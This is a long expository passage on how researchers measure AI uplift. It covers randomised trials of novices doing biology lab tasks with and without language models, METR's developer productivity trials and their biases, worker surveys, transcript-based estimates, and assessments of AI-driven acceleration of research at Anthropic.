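OpenAI's researchers were surprised by how easily participants could find dangerous biological information online without AI. OpenAI infers that the main obstacle is more likely to be laboratory access and expertise than information. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 used a biological weapon. Biological attacks could be rare because of these practical obstacles or because few people want to carry one out, and the record doesn't show which explanation is right.

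A better plan raises the risk only if someone can carry it out. Suppose 5% of novices can write a workable plan without AI and 17% can with it, and that 1% of those with a workable plan could complete the practical work. AI then raises overall success from 5 to 17 people in 10,000, which is the same 3.4-fold rise as for the written plans. But the people who need AI to write the plan may also be worse in the laboratory. If only 0.2% of them could do the practical work, overall success would rise to about 7.4 in 10,000, or about 1.5 times the rate without AI.

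The ratio could also be larger in practice than on paper, because a model that helps with planning may then help with the practical work by explaining why a step failed or what to try next. Anthropic says it is unsure how its trial results translate into real-world uplift, which it estimates with a probabilistic model. Written plans give no information about how well a model helps with laboratory work, so Hong and colleagues put their novices in a laboratory.

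## Measuring help with hands-on laboratory work

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public test of whether AI helps beginners do practical biology. Its 153 novices worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours each. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The assessors didn't know who had AI.

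The results, published in February 2026, showed no significant difference between the groups on the main measure. It is easy to read too much into this, because hardly anyone in either group finished the tasks that the measure counted.

### What the novices had to do

The trial had five tasks. Participants began with micropipetting (measuring out very small volumes of liquid). They then did three core tasks: cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning, and producing a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. Finally, they measured the amount of RNA in a sample. The core tasks resemble stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but Hong and colleagues chose safe materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody could combine the products into something dangerous.

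Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could repeat a task as often as time allowed.

These conditions were easier than a real attacker's because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to link the tasks into one project. They were also harder in some ways, because participants had only 156 hours and no outside help.

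### Results

Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
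| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Cell culture came closest to significance, with a p-value of 0.059. Hong and colleagues had planned a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, and a two-sided test would give a p-value nearly twice as large.

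Other measures of cell culture also favoured AI. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average, if those who never succeeded are counted as taking the whole trial. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than the comparison of all participants, because access to AI might affect who keeps attending. The researchers also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests.

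Since so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also measured how far each person got. They divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people completed the step with AI than without it. A statistical model of this progress estimated the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. But the 21 results overlap, because anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had also passed the first four, so an early lead shows up again at each later step. The researchers had chosen one halfway mark per task in advance. At those marks, the AI group led in three tasks and was level in virus production, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

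### What the trial could detect

Suppose AI really doubles the rate of completing the core tasks, from 6.6% to 13.2%. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial would need about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting this, or about 250 with a one-sided test. This trial had 76 people in one group and 77 in the other.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues calculated its chance of finding a significant effect, using the success rate they had observed without AI. If AI doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to about 12%, the chance was 36%. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance was 73%.

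"No significant difference" means only that the results would not be surprising if AI had no effect. They would also be unsurprising under many other assumptions. The interval for the risk ratio ranges from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. If two more people with AI had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

The trial does provide evidence against a large gain in percentage points. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result before it was known. The median prediction was that 12% of participants would finish without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 points. The trial's 95% interval for the gain runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points, so a 15-point gain is very unlikely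 under its conditions.

The forecasters may still have been right about the ratio, because an increase from 12% to 27% is 2.25-fold, which is inside the interval. Their clearest mistake was overestimating how many novices would finish at all. The virologists were furthest off, with median predictions of 30% without AI and 40% with it.

### What pooling the tasks adds

Hong and colleagues tried to get more out of the data with a model that used all five tasks together. In outline, it assumes that

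log odds of success = ease of the task + skill of the person + effect of AI on that task

where the last term applies only to people with AI. Including each person's skill matters because the same people tended to succeed repeatedly. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, only about two people in each group would have completed the core tasks, instead of four and five.

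The model also treats AI's effects on the five tasks as related. It estimates a typical effect and how much the effects vary around it, then pulls each task's estimate towards the typical one. Noisy estimates move the most. For cloning, the raw effect on the log-odds scale is about −0.20, with a standard error of 0.43. Suppose the typical effect is +0.35 and effects vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.2. Weighting the two figures by their precision gives +0.25, so AI now seems to help with cloning, whereas the raw estimate suggested harm.

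The full model estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical laboratory task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% *credible interval* from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model and its starting assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. The estimated probability of any improvement was 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimated ratio was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The raw ratio for those three tasks was 0.79, so the estimated improvement comes from information the model used from other tasks.

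The model may be wrong to pull the estimate for cloning towards those for the other tasks. The AI gave worse advice on cloning than on cell culture, so its effect on cloning may really be different. Five tasks are also too few to show reliably how much the effect varies from task to task.

The tasks were not independent either. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the AI group's lead in cell culture gave more of its members a chance at the later task. Among people who had succeeded at cell culture, about 26% with AI and 21% without it went on to produce the virus. That is a ratio of about 1.2, compared with 1.54 for the whole groups. (Random assignment doesn't protect this narrower comparison, because AI may have changed who got through cell culture.)

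Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Several versions of the model gave similar overall estimates but differed on individual tasks. The result is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit and makes a very large one less likely, but it can't replace a bigger trial.

### Where the cloning attempts went wrong

Cloning was the only task where the AI group had the lower success rate. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the chat logs and laboratory notebooks to find out why. Their analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, was a joint project of SecureBio and RAND and came out in November 2026.

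Before starting the practical work on this task, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and how to join them. They could do this on a computer, so one might have expected a language model to help. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 succeeded at the task. The other 44 therefore seemed to have known what to use but failed at the practical work.

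The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recorded what each person used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 used the wrong pieces and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. The other 29 made an attempt that could have worked.

The success rate for the practical work is 41% (12 of 29 people), rather than 21% (12 of 56). The 41% is probably too high as an estimate for everyone, because people who worked out the right combination may also have been more careful at the bench, and those who chose wrongly might have failed even with the right materials. If all 60 had started with a workable combination and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes, or 32% of the AI group, compared with the 18% who succeeded in the internet group.

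This shows that bad advice from the models could account for a good part of the failure in the AI group. It is not an estimate of uplift, because the internet group also had to choose the pieces and might have gained from the right answer.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and handle poorly written prompts better. The team expects that a new trial could find more uplift. Better advice makes this plausible, but someone still has to test whether novices would follow it and complete the practical work.

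### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Much of the disagreement about how to interpret the trial concerns *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. If practical biology depends mainly on it, a chatbot that explains what to do removes only a small part of the difficulty.

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that tacit knowledge, the skill that written instructions don't convey, is a serious barrier. Written methods have been available for decades, yet many people still fail when they try to follow them. A beginner told to handle something gently doesn't know how gentle is gentle enough and may not notice the damage. Biologists learn these things over years of failed attempts, usually with an experienced colleague nearby. Olvera points to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and trained specialists, whose attempt to spread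 anthrax harmed nobody because of a series of technical mistakes. She accepts that automated laboratories and AI that watches people work could eventually supply some of the missing skill, but today's automated systems need experts to set them up for each new job.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a long method reliably, and years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills. They also point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students, some still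 at high school, take part each year in iGEM, a competition in engineering living things.

Neither argument is conclusive. Aum Shinrikyo is a single case, and it involved people with scientific training, so it is unclear how much of its failure came from a lack of hands-on skill and how much from poor decisions. The degree figures show that many people can learn laboratory work with teachers and a well-run laboratory, which a person working alone in secret does not have.

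The trial gives some support to each side. Over half of the novices without AI succeeded at cell culture with no teacher, although the researchers had expected it to be hard because it requires sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye. This fits Jia and colleagues' view that people can pick up basic skills quickly. But about 94% of the participants did not complete the three core tasks in eight weeks, which fits Olvera's view that a whole sequence is much harder than its parts. The notebook analysis weakens this support for Olvera's view, since many cloning failures began with a wrong choice on the computer.

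Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. This suggests that some practical knowledge is easier to show than to describe, but that a novice can learn some of it without an apprenticeship. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI lowered their estimate of how much it helped, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

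People still disagree about which skills the easiest route to causing harm requires, and the trial was not designed to resolve this. It tested participants on safe stand-ins in a laboratory they had not set up themselves.

### A pilot with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, published in December 2025, reports a much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, which takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's model o1 and the internet, and five had the internet alone.

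On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days' work, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without, and chemical analysis confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without. With groups this small, an ordinary two-sided test would find a significant effect only if the numbers of successes differed by at least four. Staff also gave hints to people who were stuck, so it is hard to know how either group would have done without that help.

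The Los Alamos researchers also watched participants use the AI. In an earlier version of the study, a ChatGPT interface with voice and video repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Participants found the voice and video distracting and went back to reading text. The o1 model mostly avoided referring to nonexistent buttons, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

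From this experience, the pilot's researchers argue for "description over power". They write that formal hypothesis tests do not make sense in uplift studies because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They recommend instead recording what mistakes people make and how they use the AI at each stage. They would also divide the work into separate segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next, and choose tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. Such tasks may be too hard even with AI, as the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial were for nearly everyone.

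The argument against hypothesis tests is less convincing as an argument against measuring the size of the effect. Differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them and assign them at random. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the larger trial, writes for METR that a key benefit of that trial was to establish how well novices do without much help, which experts had disagreed about. Knowing this will make it easier to interpret a gain of, say, 15 percentage points in a later trial.

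The forecasters' answers show how much the size of the effect can matter to a decision. Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that a repeat of the trial found 5% of novices succeeding without AI and 25% with it. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. These estimates are opinions about risk, not measurements of it, but a description of how novices use a chatbot would not have given the forecasters an effect size to consider.

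Researchers still need a description of how participants worked to explain a result. Without the notebooks, the cloning failures would have looked like a lack of manual skill. The trial collected those notebooks from a large group under controlled conditions, so a single study can both measure an effect and describe the work behind it.

### Laboratory trials with newer models

No randomised laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) still relies on the 2025 trial for its evidence on laboratory tasks.

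Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) mentions early-stage laboratory trials, though the trial it reports was on paper only. Ten novices used the company's model, Beam, and ten used another model, Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial had no comparison group without AI.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is more worrying. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute's internal studies found that novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The institute also found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. The fivefold figure applies only to written plans. The novices' success at laboratory tasks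 doesn't by itself show uplift from AI, since most novices in the 2025 trial managed cell culture without it.

Active Site, the nonprofit that ran that trial, intends to repeat it, according to its summary *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* Whether a repeat of the same size would be informative depends on how much the models have improved. If 5% of novices finished the core tasks without AI and 25% finished with it, detecting the difference with 80% power would take only about 46 people per group. But after the forecasters saw the 2025 results, their median prediction was that 7% of novices with AI would finish in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If 6.6% still finished without AI, detecting even the difference predicted for 2030 would take about 650 people per group.

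## Measuring how much AI speeds up work when few will work without it

Hong and colleagues could keep AI away from their control group partly because the participants were beginners doing work they had no other reason to do. A programmer who uses AI every day on the job, however, gives something up by joining a trial that may forbid it, and the programmers who expect to lose the most are the most likely to stay away. METR encountered this problem when it ran the same kind of trial twice, first in early 2025 and again starting that August.

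### Sixteen developers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial. METR recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

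The researchers measured the percentage change in completion time:

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time without AI] − 1

A value of −50% means that tasks take half as long, so the developer works twice as fast.

Tasks took an estimated 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, so a task that takes two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%, which would have brought the same task down to 1 hour 36 minutes. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

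Because the developers listed their tasks before the coin flip, AI could not change what counted as a task. Studies that count lines of code or finished changes lack this protection, since AI-written code can be longer without doing more, and a developer can split one change into three. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, compares METR's slowdown with field experiments in which developers finished 26% more tasks a week with AI. The reviewers suspect that AI helps with new code and helps less, or does harm, in old and complicated projects like the ones METR studied, but no study in their review was designed to test this.

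The coin flip determined whether developers were allowed to use AI, so the 19% slowdown is an intention-to-treat effect. Developers with permission could still work by hand whenever they thought AI would not help. The slowdown therefore suggests that they often used AI when it made them slower and didn't notice.

Becker and colleagues looked for the cause among 21 possible factors. They found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and nothing clear about the other ten. A participant who joined the online discussion *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* suggested another explanation, based on experience outside the trial. While a prompt was running, it was tempting to open social media and stay there long after the answer had arrived. The interval for this participant's own result ran from 200% slower to 40% faster, so although the trial produced a usable average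 for the group, it gave almost no information about any one member. The average also applies only to tools from the first half of 2025, used by people who knew their code very well.

### A second trial that developers avoided

In February 2026 METR published results from a larger trial of the same design, with 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

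| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. The estimates suggest that the returning developers went from a clear slowdown to a probable speedup, as one would expect from better tools. But METR (2026) considers the data unreliable for several reasons, most of which concern the no-AI condition.

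More developers than before refused to take part, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some developers may have refused because of the lower pay.

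Some developers were also less likely to finish a task after the coin flip assigned it to the no-AI condition, and one finished none of those tasks. Because people tend to abandon long tasks, this can make AI appear to save less time than it does. Suppose a developer submits equal numbers of one-hour and five-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for both. The averages are 1.5 hours with AI and 3 hours without. If the developer abandons half of the five-hour tasks in the no-AI condition, the average finished task there takes only 2.3 hours, and the measured saving falls from 50% to 36%. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts of task length, as Becker and colleagues did, removes only the part of this bias that is predictable from the forecasts.

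Recorded times were unreliable too. By late 2025 many developers were using agents, AI tools that carry out a whole task with little supervision, and working on something else while they waited. Someone who runs two tasks at once for an hour may record an hour for each, which counts the same hour twice. Some developers also reported that how many tests and how much documentation they wrote depended on whether they had AI, so the recorded times were not always for comparable work.

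METR believes that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, mainly because participants said so. It considers the trial very weak evidence of the size of that increase.

### What withheld tasks do to the estimate

Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 60% of a developer's tasks and 50% on the other 40%, and that all the tasks would take equally long by hand. The average saving is

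0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50% = 23%

If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI helps with most, 60 ordinary tasks and 20 AI-friendly ones remain out of every 100. Ordinary tasks are then three-quarters of the total, so the average saving is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 50%, or about 16%. If the developer withholds all of the AI-friendly tasks, the average saving is 5%.

Randomisation does not correct this, because the tasks are missing before assignment, so the comparison is fair only for the tasks that remain. A larger trial would not help either. It would narrow the interval around 5%, and a reader might mistake that precision for accuracy.

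The loss can be larger when tasks differ in length. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one task of the kind the developer described, which takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. Together the ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task from the trial, the measured saving is zero.

An analyst who knew how many tasks were missing could set limits on the time saved over all tasks. If developers withheld 20 of every 100 tasks and the measured saving on the rest was 16%, the overall saving would be between about 13%, if AI saved no time on the missing tasks, and 33%, if it did them instantly. This assumes that AI doesn't slow the missing tasks down. METR knows roughly what share of developers withheld something, but can't work out from that what share of tasks they withheld, and nobody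 knows what the people who refused to join would have submitted.

METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound on the true speedup. That depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI helps with. If their guesses about individual tasks were worthless, withholding tasks would not bias the estimate in either direction. Developers in the first trial badly misjudged the average effect, but they could still have known that AI is better at writing a test than at untangling an old module. The bias is probably real, but its size is unknown.

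### Trials that ask less of the control group

METR has proposed several changes to the design. The simplest is to set the tasks instead of letting developers choose them. Developers then can't hold back the tasks where AI would help most, and they give up AI for an afternoon instead of for half of their work. But the set tasks may not resemble real work. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers with AI built a basic web server 56% faster. Few programmers spend much of their time on this kind of task, and the AI's training data probably included many examples of it. Setting the tasks can therefore replace an underestimate of AI's benefits with an overestimate.

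METR could also randomly assign each developer to use AI for all of their work or none of it. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks. But more would refuse to take part, because those who dislike giving up AI for half of their work would dislike giving it up entirely even more. Comparing different people would also make the estimate less precise.

*Paid abstention* means offering people enough money to work without AI. Suppose half of a group save 10% of their time with AI and would give it up for $50 an hour, while the other half save 50% and want $200. A trial that pays $50 recruits only the first half and measures a saving of 10%, while one that pays $200 recruits everybody and measures 30%. Researchers could offer different amounts at random and see whether the estimated saving rises with the pay. If it is still rising at the highest amount, the trial is missing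 the people who gain most. METR suggests keeping such experiments short and intense, which would limit the cost.

Even with full compliance, Y(0) would be ambiguous, because a developer who has delegated most coding to AI for a year may be slower by hand than before. Taking AI away from that developer measures how much speed they would lose now, which can be more than they gained by adopting it.

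Employers can also use a *phased roll-out*. A company that plans to buy an AI tool for everyone can choose at random which teams get it in January and which in June, and compare them in between. Fewer people object because nobody has to give up tools they already have. But this also means the waiting teams keep using their existing AI, so the comparison shows what the new tool adds to the old ones. The comparison period is short and covers the months when people are still learning. Companies also tend to judge the result by counts of finished tasks, which AI can inflate. Michels and colleagues cite data from software teams in which the time spent reviewing code rose by 441%. If programmers finish sooner but leave their colleagues more to check, counting the programmers' finished tasks will exaggerate the benefit to the team.

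### Why time saved overstates value gained

All of these designs measure time or output, and they depend on which tasks people do. AI changes that. Someone who can build a chart in five minutes will build more charts, including some that nobody needed. METR (2026) therefore separates three kinds of uplift:

- *Uplift on old tasks* compares the time that a typical day's work from before AI would take without AI and with it.
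- *Uplift on new tasks* makes the same comparison for the work that people choose now that they have AI.
- *Uplift in value* is the increase in the worth of what a person produces, allowing for the change of tasks.

METR's example is a software engineer with an eight-hour day who writes documents and makes changes to a program. A document always takes an hour. A change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of the day's work is √(documents × changes), so the engineer does best by spending four hours on each kind of work.

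| Work | Documents | Changes | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen before AI | 4 | 0.8 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Chosen with AI | 4 | 4 | 24 | 8 |

The old day's work now takes 4.8 hours instead of eight, an uplift of 8/4.8 = 1.67. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, an uplift of 3. Value has risen by a factor of 2.24, from √3.2 to √16.

An engineer who tells a survey that AI makes today's work three times as fast is therefore right, but the work is worth only 2.24 times as much, because without AI nobody in that job would have spent 20 hours on four changes. Economists have the same problem with price indices when they value today's shopping at the prices of ten years ago, because it includes things that people started to buy only when they became cheap.

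*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) models people who divide a fixed amount of time so as to produce the most value. In this model, uplift on old tasks is always the lowest, uplift on new tasks is the highest, and uplift in value is between them or equal to one of them. This order may not hold for real people, who may use AI because it is pleasant or because they wrongly think it is quicker, as the developers studied by Becker and colleagues did.

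The gap grows as AI gets better at some tasks and not at others. METR calls tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick "Cadillac tasks". Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and the rest on work that AI doesn't affect. Measured by time, the week's uplift is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. If the website hardly matters, the uplift in value is close to 1, or below it.

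The same problem affects estimates for the whole economy. METR discusses a 2025 estimate by Tamkin and McCrory, who found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%. They put the resulting gain in productivity at roughly 17%. But the 80% comes from the requests people chose to send to Claude. One of their categories covers preparing reports, memos and other documents. Claude may make a memo five times as fast to write if it restates material the user already has, but not if it needs a week of enquiries. If people shift towards the first kind, the measured time saving can be very large while the gain in value stays small.

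### Asking workers what AI is worth to them

A survey needs no control group because respondents estimate how they would work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked separately how AI changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer for speed was that AI made people three times as fast. METR asked about value in three ways, including how many copies of the respondent, without AI, an employer would need to hire as a replacement. The median answers for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

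The median respondent put the value multiplier at 2 in March 2026, recalled it as 1.3 in March 2025, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. The 2025 figure fits what developers believed at the time, but METR's trial measured a slowdown in that period, so the later figures deserve some suspicion.

The sample may also be skewed, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR guesses that they had learned from the earlier trial to distrust their impressions, but says they may have overcorrected or may simply do different work. The researchers also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. Two of them had public work to check, and METR was confident that both had overstated the change.

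METR tried to check the answers by asking how much salary respondents would give up to keep AI. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep it for a month. This figure doesn't show how much AI adds, because the employer receives most of the value of faster work. Respondents also didn't have to pay the amount they named. METR would like a later survey to take AI away from some respondents for a month, which would give people a reason to answer carefully. It also recommends asking managers, who see more of what the work is worth.

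### Estimating time from transcripts

Coding agents record every session, and these records offer another way to estimate the speedup without an experiment. METR analysed 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. It measured each person's time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows each day in which they typed something. A language model then read summaries of the transcripts and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful results by hand. Dividing that estimate by the time spent with AI gave time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person.

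The control condition here is a language model's guess of how long the work would have taken without AI. METR compared the model's guesses with 34 human estimates and found that they were usually within a factor of two or three, and tended to be too high. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 1.5-fold time saving from a tenfold one, but not to determine whether a particular person's saving was threefold or fivefold. The guesses are too high probably in part because specialists do their own work faster than a general engineer would. They are also too high because the model tended to count sessions that the user abandoned without complaint as successes.

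A second bias is that transcripts exist only for work people gave to AI. In METR's illustration, a researcher spends four hours coding with AI at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings. At the old speed, that work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so the overall uplift is 20/8 = 2.5 on new tasks. The uplift on old tasks is lower. If the researcher's day before AI also had four hours of each, the same coding now takes one hour and the meetings still take four, so the uplift is 8/5 = 1.6.

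The transcripts also contain Cadillac tasks. In a small sample, one staff member judged that 3.5 of eight tasks would not have been done without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time needed to do all eight by hand. METR therefore treats its estimated time savings as a soft upper limit on each person's real gain. The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average. METR's first trial, in which developers mostly did one task at a time, might have missed this kind of gain, or the extra agents may mostly have been doing work that could wait.

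### Why faster coding need not mean faster research

AI companies want to know how much AI speeds up AI research, because a large enough effect could lead to better models that speed up the research further. Coding is only part of that work. A four-week project might have one week of coding, one week of reading and planning, and two weeks of waiting for experiments to run on a fixed number of chips. If AI makes coding five times as fast, the project takes 3.2 weeks and the speedup is 1.25. Instant coding would raise it only to 1.33. Researchers can adapt, for example by planning the next study while an experiment runs, so the speedup could be larger than these figures.

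Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that research output depends equally on code and on everything else, with gains from more of either one diminishing:

research output = √(code × other work)

If the amount of code rises eightfold and the other work doesn't change, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Overall progress also depends on computing power, which AI coding tools don't supply. Kwa cites a rule of thumb that the gain in overall progress equals the gain in labour raised to the power 0.55, which here is about 1.8.

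The calculation treats every new line as worth as much as an old one. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, and half of the jobs are hardly worth doing, the eightfold rise shrinks to a doubling. Output per researcher is then 1.4 times what it was, and overall progress 1.2 times. Kwa thinks the gain per researcher is probably above 2. Some of his colleagues disagree, and counting lines can't show who is right.

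### What staff surveys at Anthropic could support

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. The company's tests were mostly too easy for the model by then, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. On the key question, Anthropic reported that no participant believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

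METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey was too weak to support the conclusion drawn from it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as sixteen who put it at zero. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening lines that their answers would help decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold. Five people at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted only those five to ask what they had meant. One of them never gave a direct answer, and METR criticised the company for counting that person as a "no".

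METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but on other grounds, including its own tests and months of public use. It also objected that even a flawless survey on whether AI can replace a researcher would not measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction, research could go much faster even though no job was fully automated.

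Later surveys at Anthropic did ask about speed, and produced large numbers. After staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to publish the wording of the question, say how long people had spent on it, and give its own view of the true figure. By October 2026, users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These figures came from informal Slack polls. METR gave them very little weight because people had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree.

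### METR's assessment of the whole company

Anthropic cannot be observed both with and without AI over the same period, so METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares the company's recent progress with its own past. The team spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising.

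The main public evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval doesn't capture all the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

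In this comparison, Y(0) is the old trend carried forward. If progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, the comparison overstates the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself raises this possibility. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, where models may be improving fastest.

A change in trend does not reveal its cause either. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. Suppose the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI multiplies it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. By the rule of thumb that Kwa cites, researchers' own output would have to be about 2.6 times as high to produce that speedup. If their output were really 12 times as high,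 progress would be almost four times as fast, well above METR's range. The staff may be answering the polls honestly, but the polls and the benchmark trend can't be measuring the same thing.

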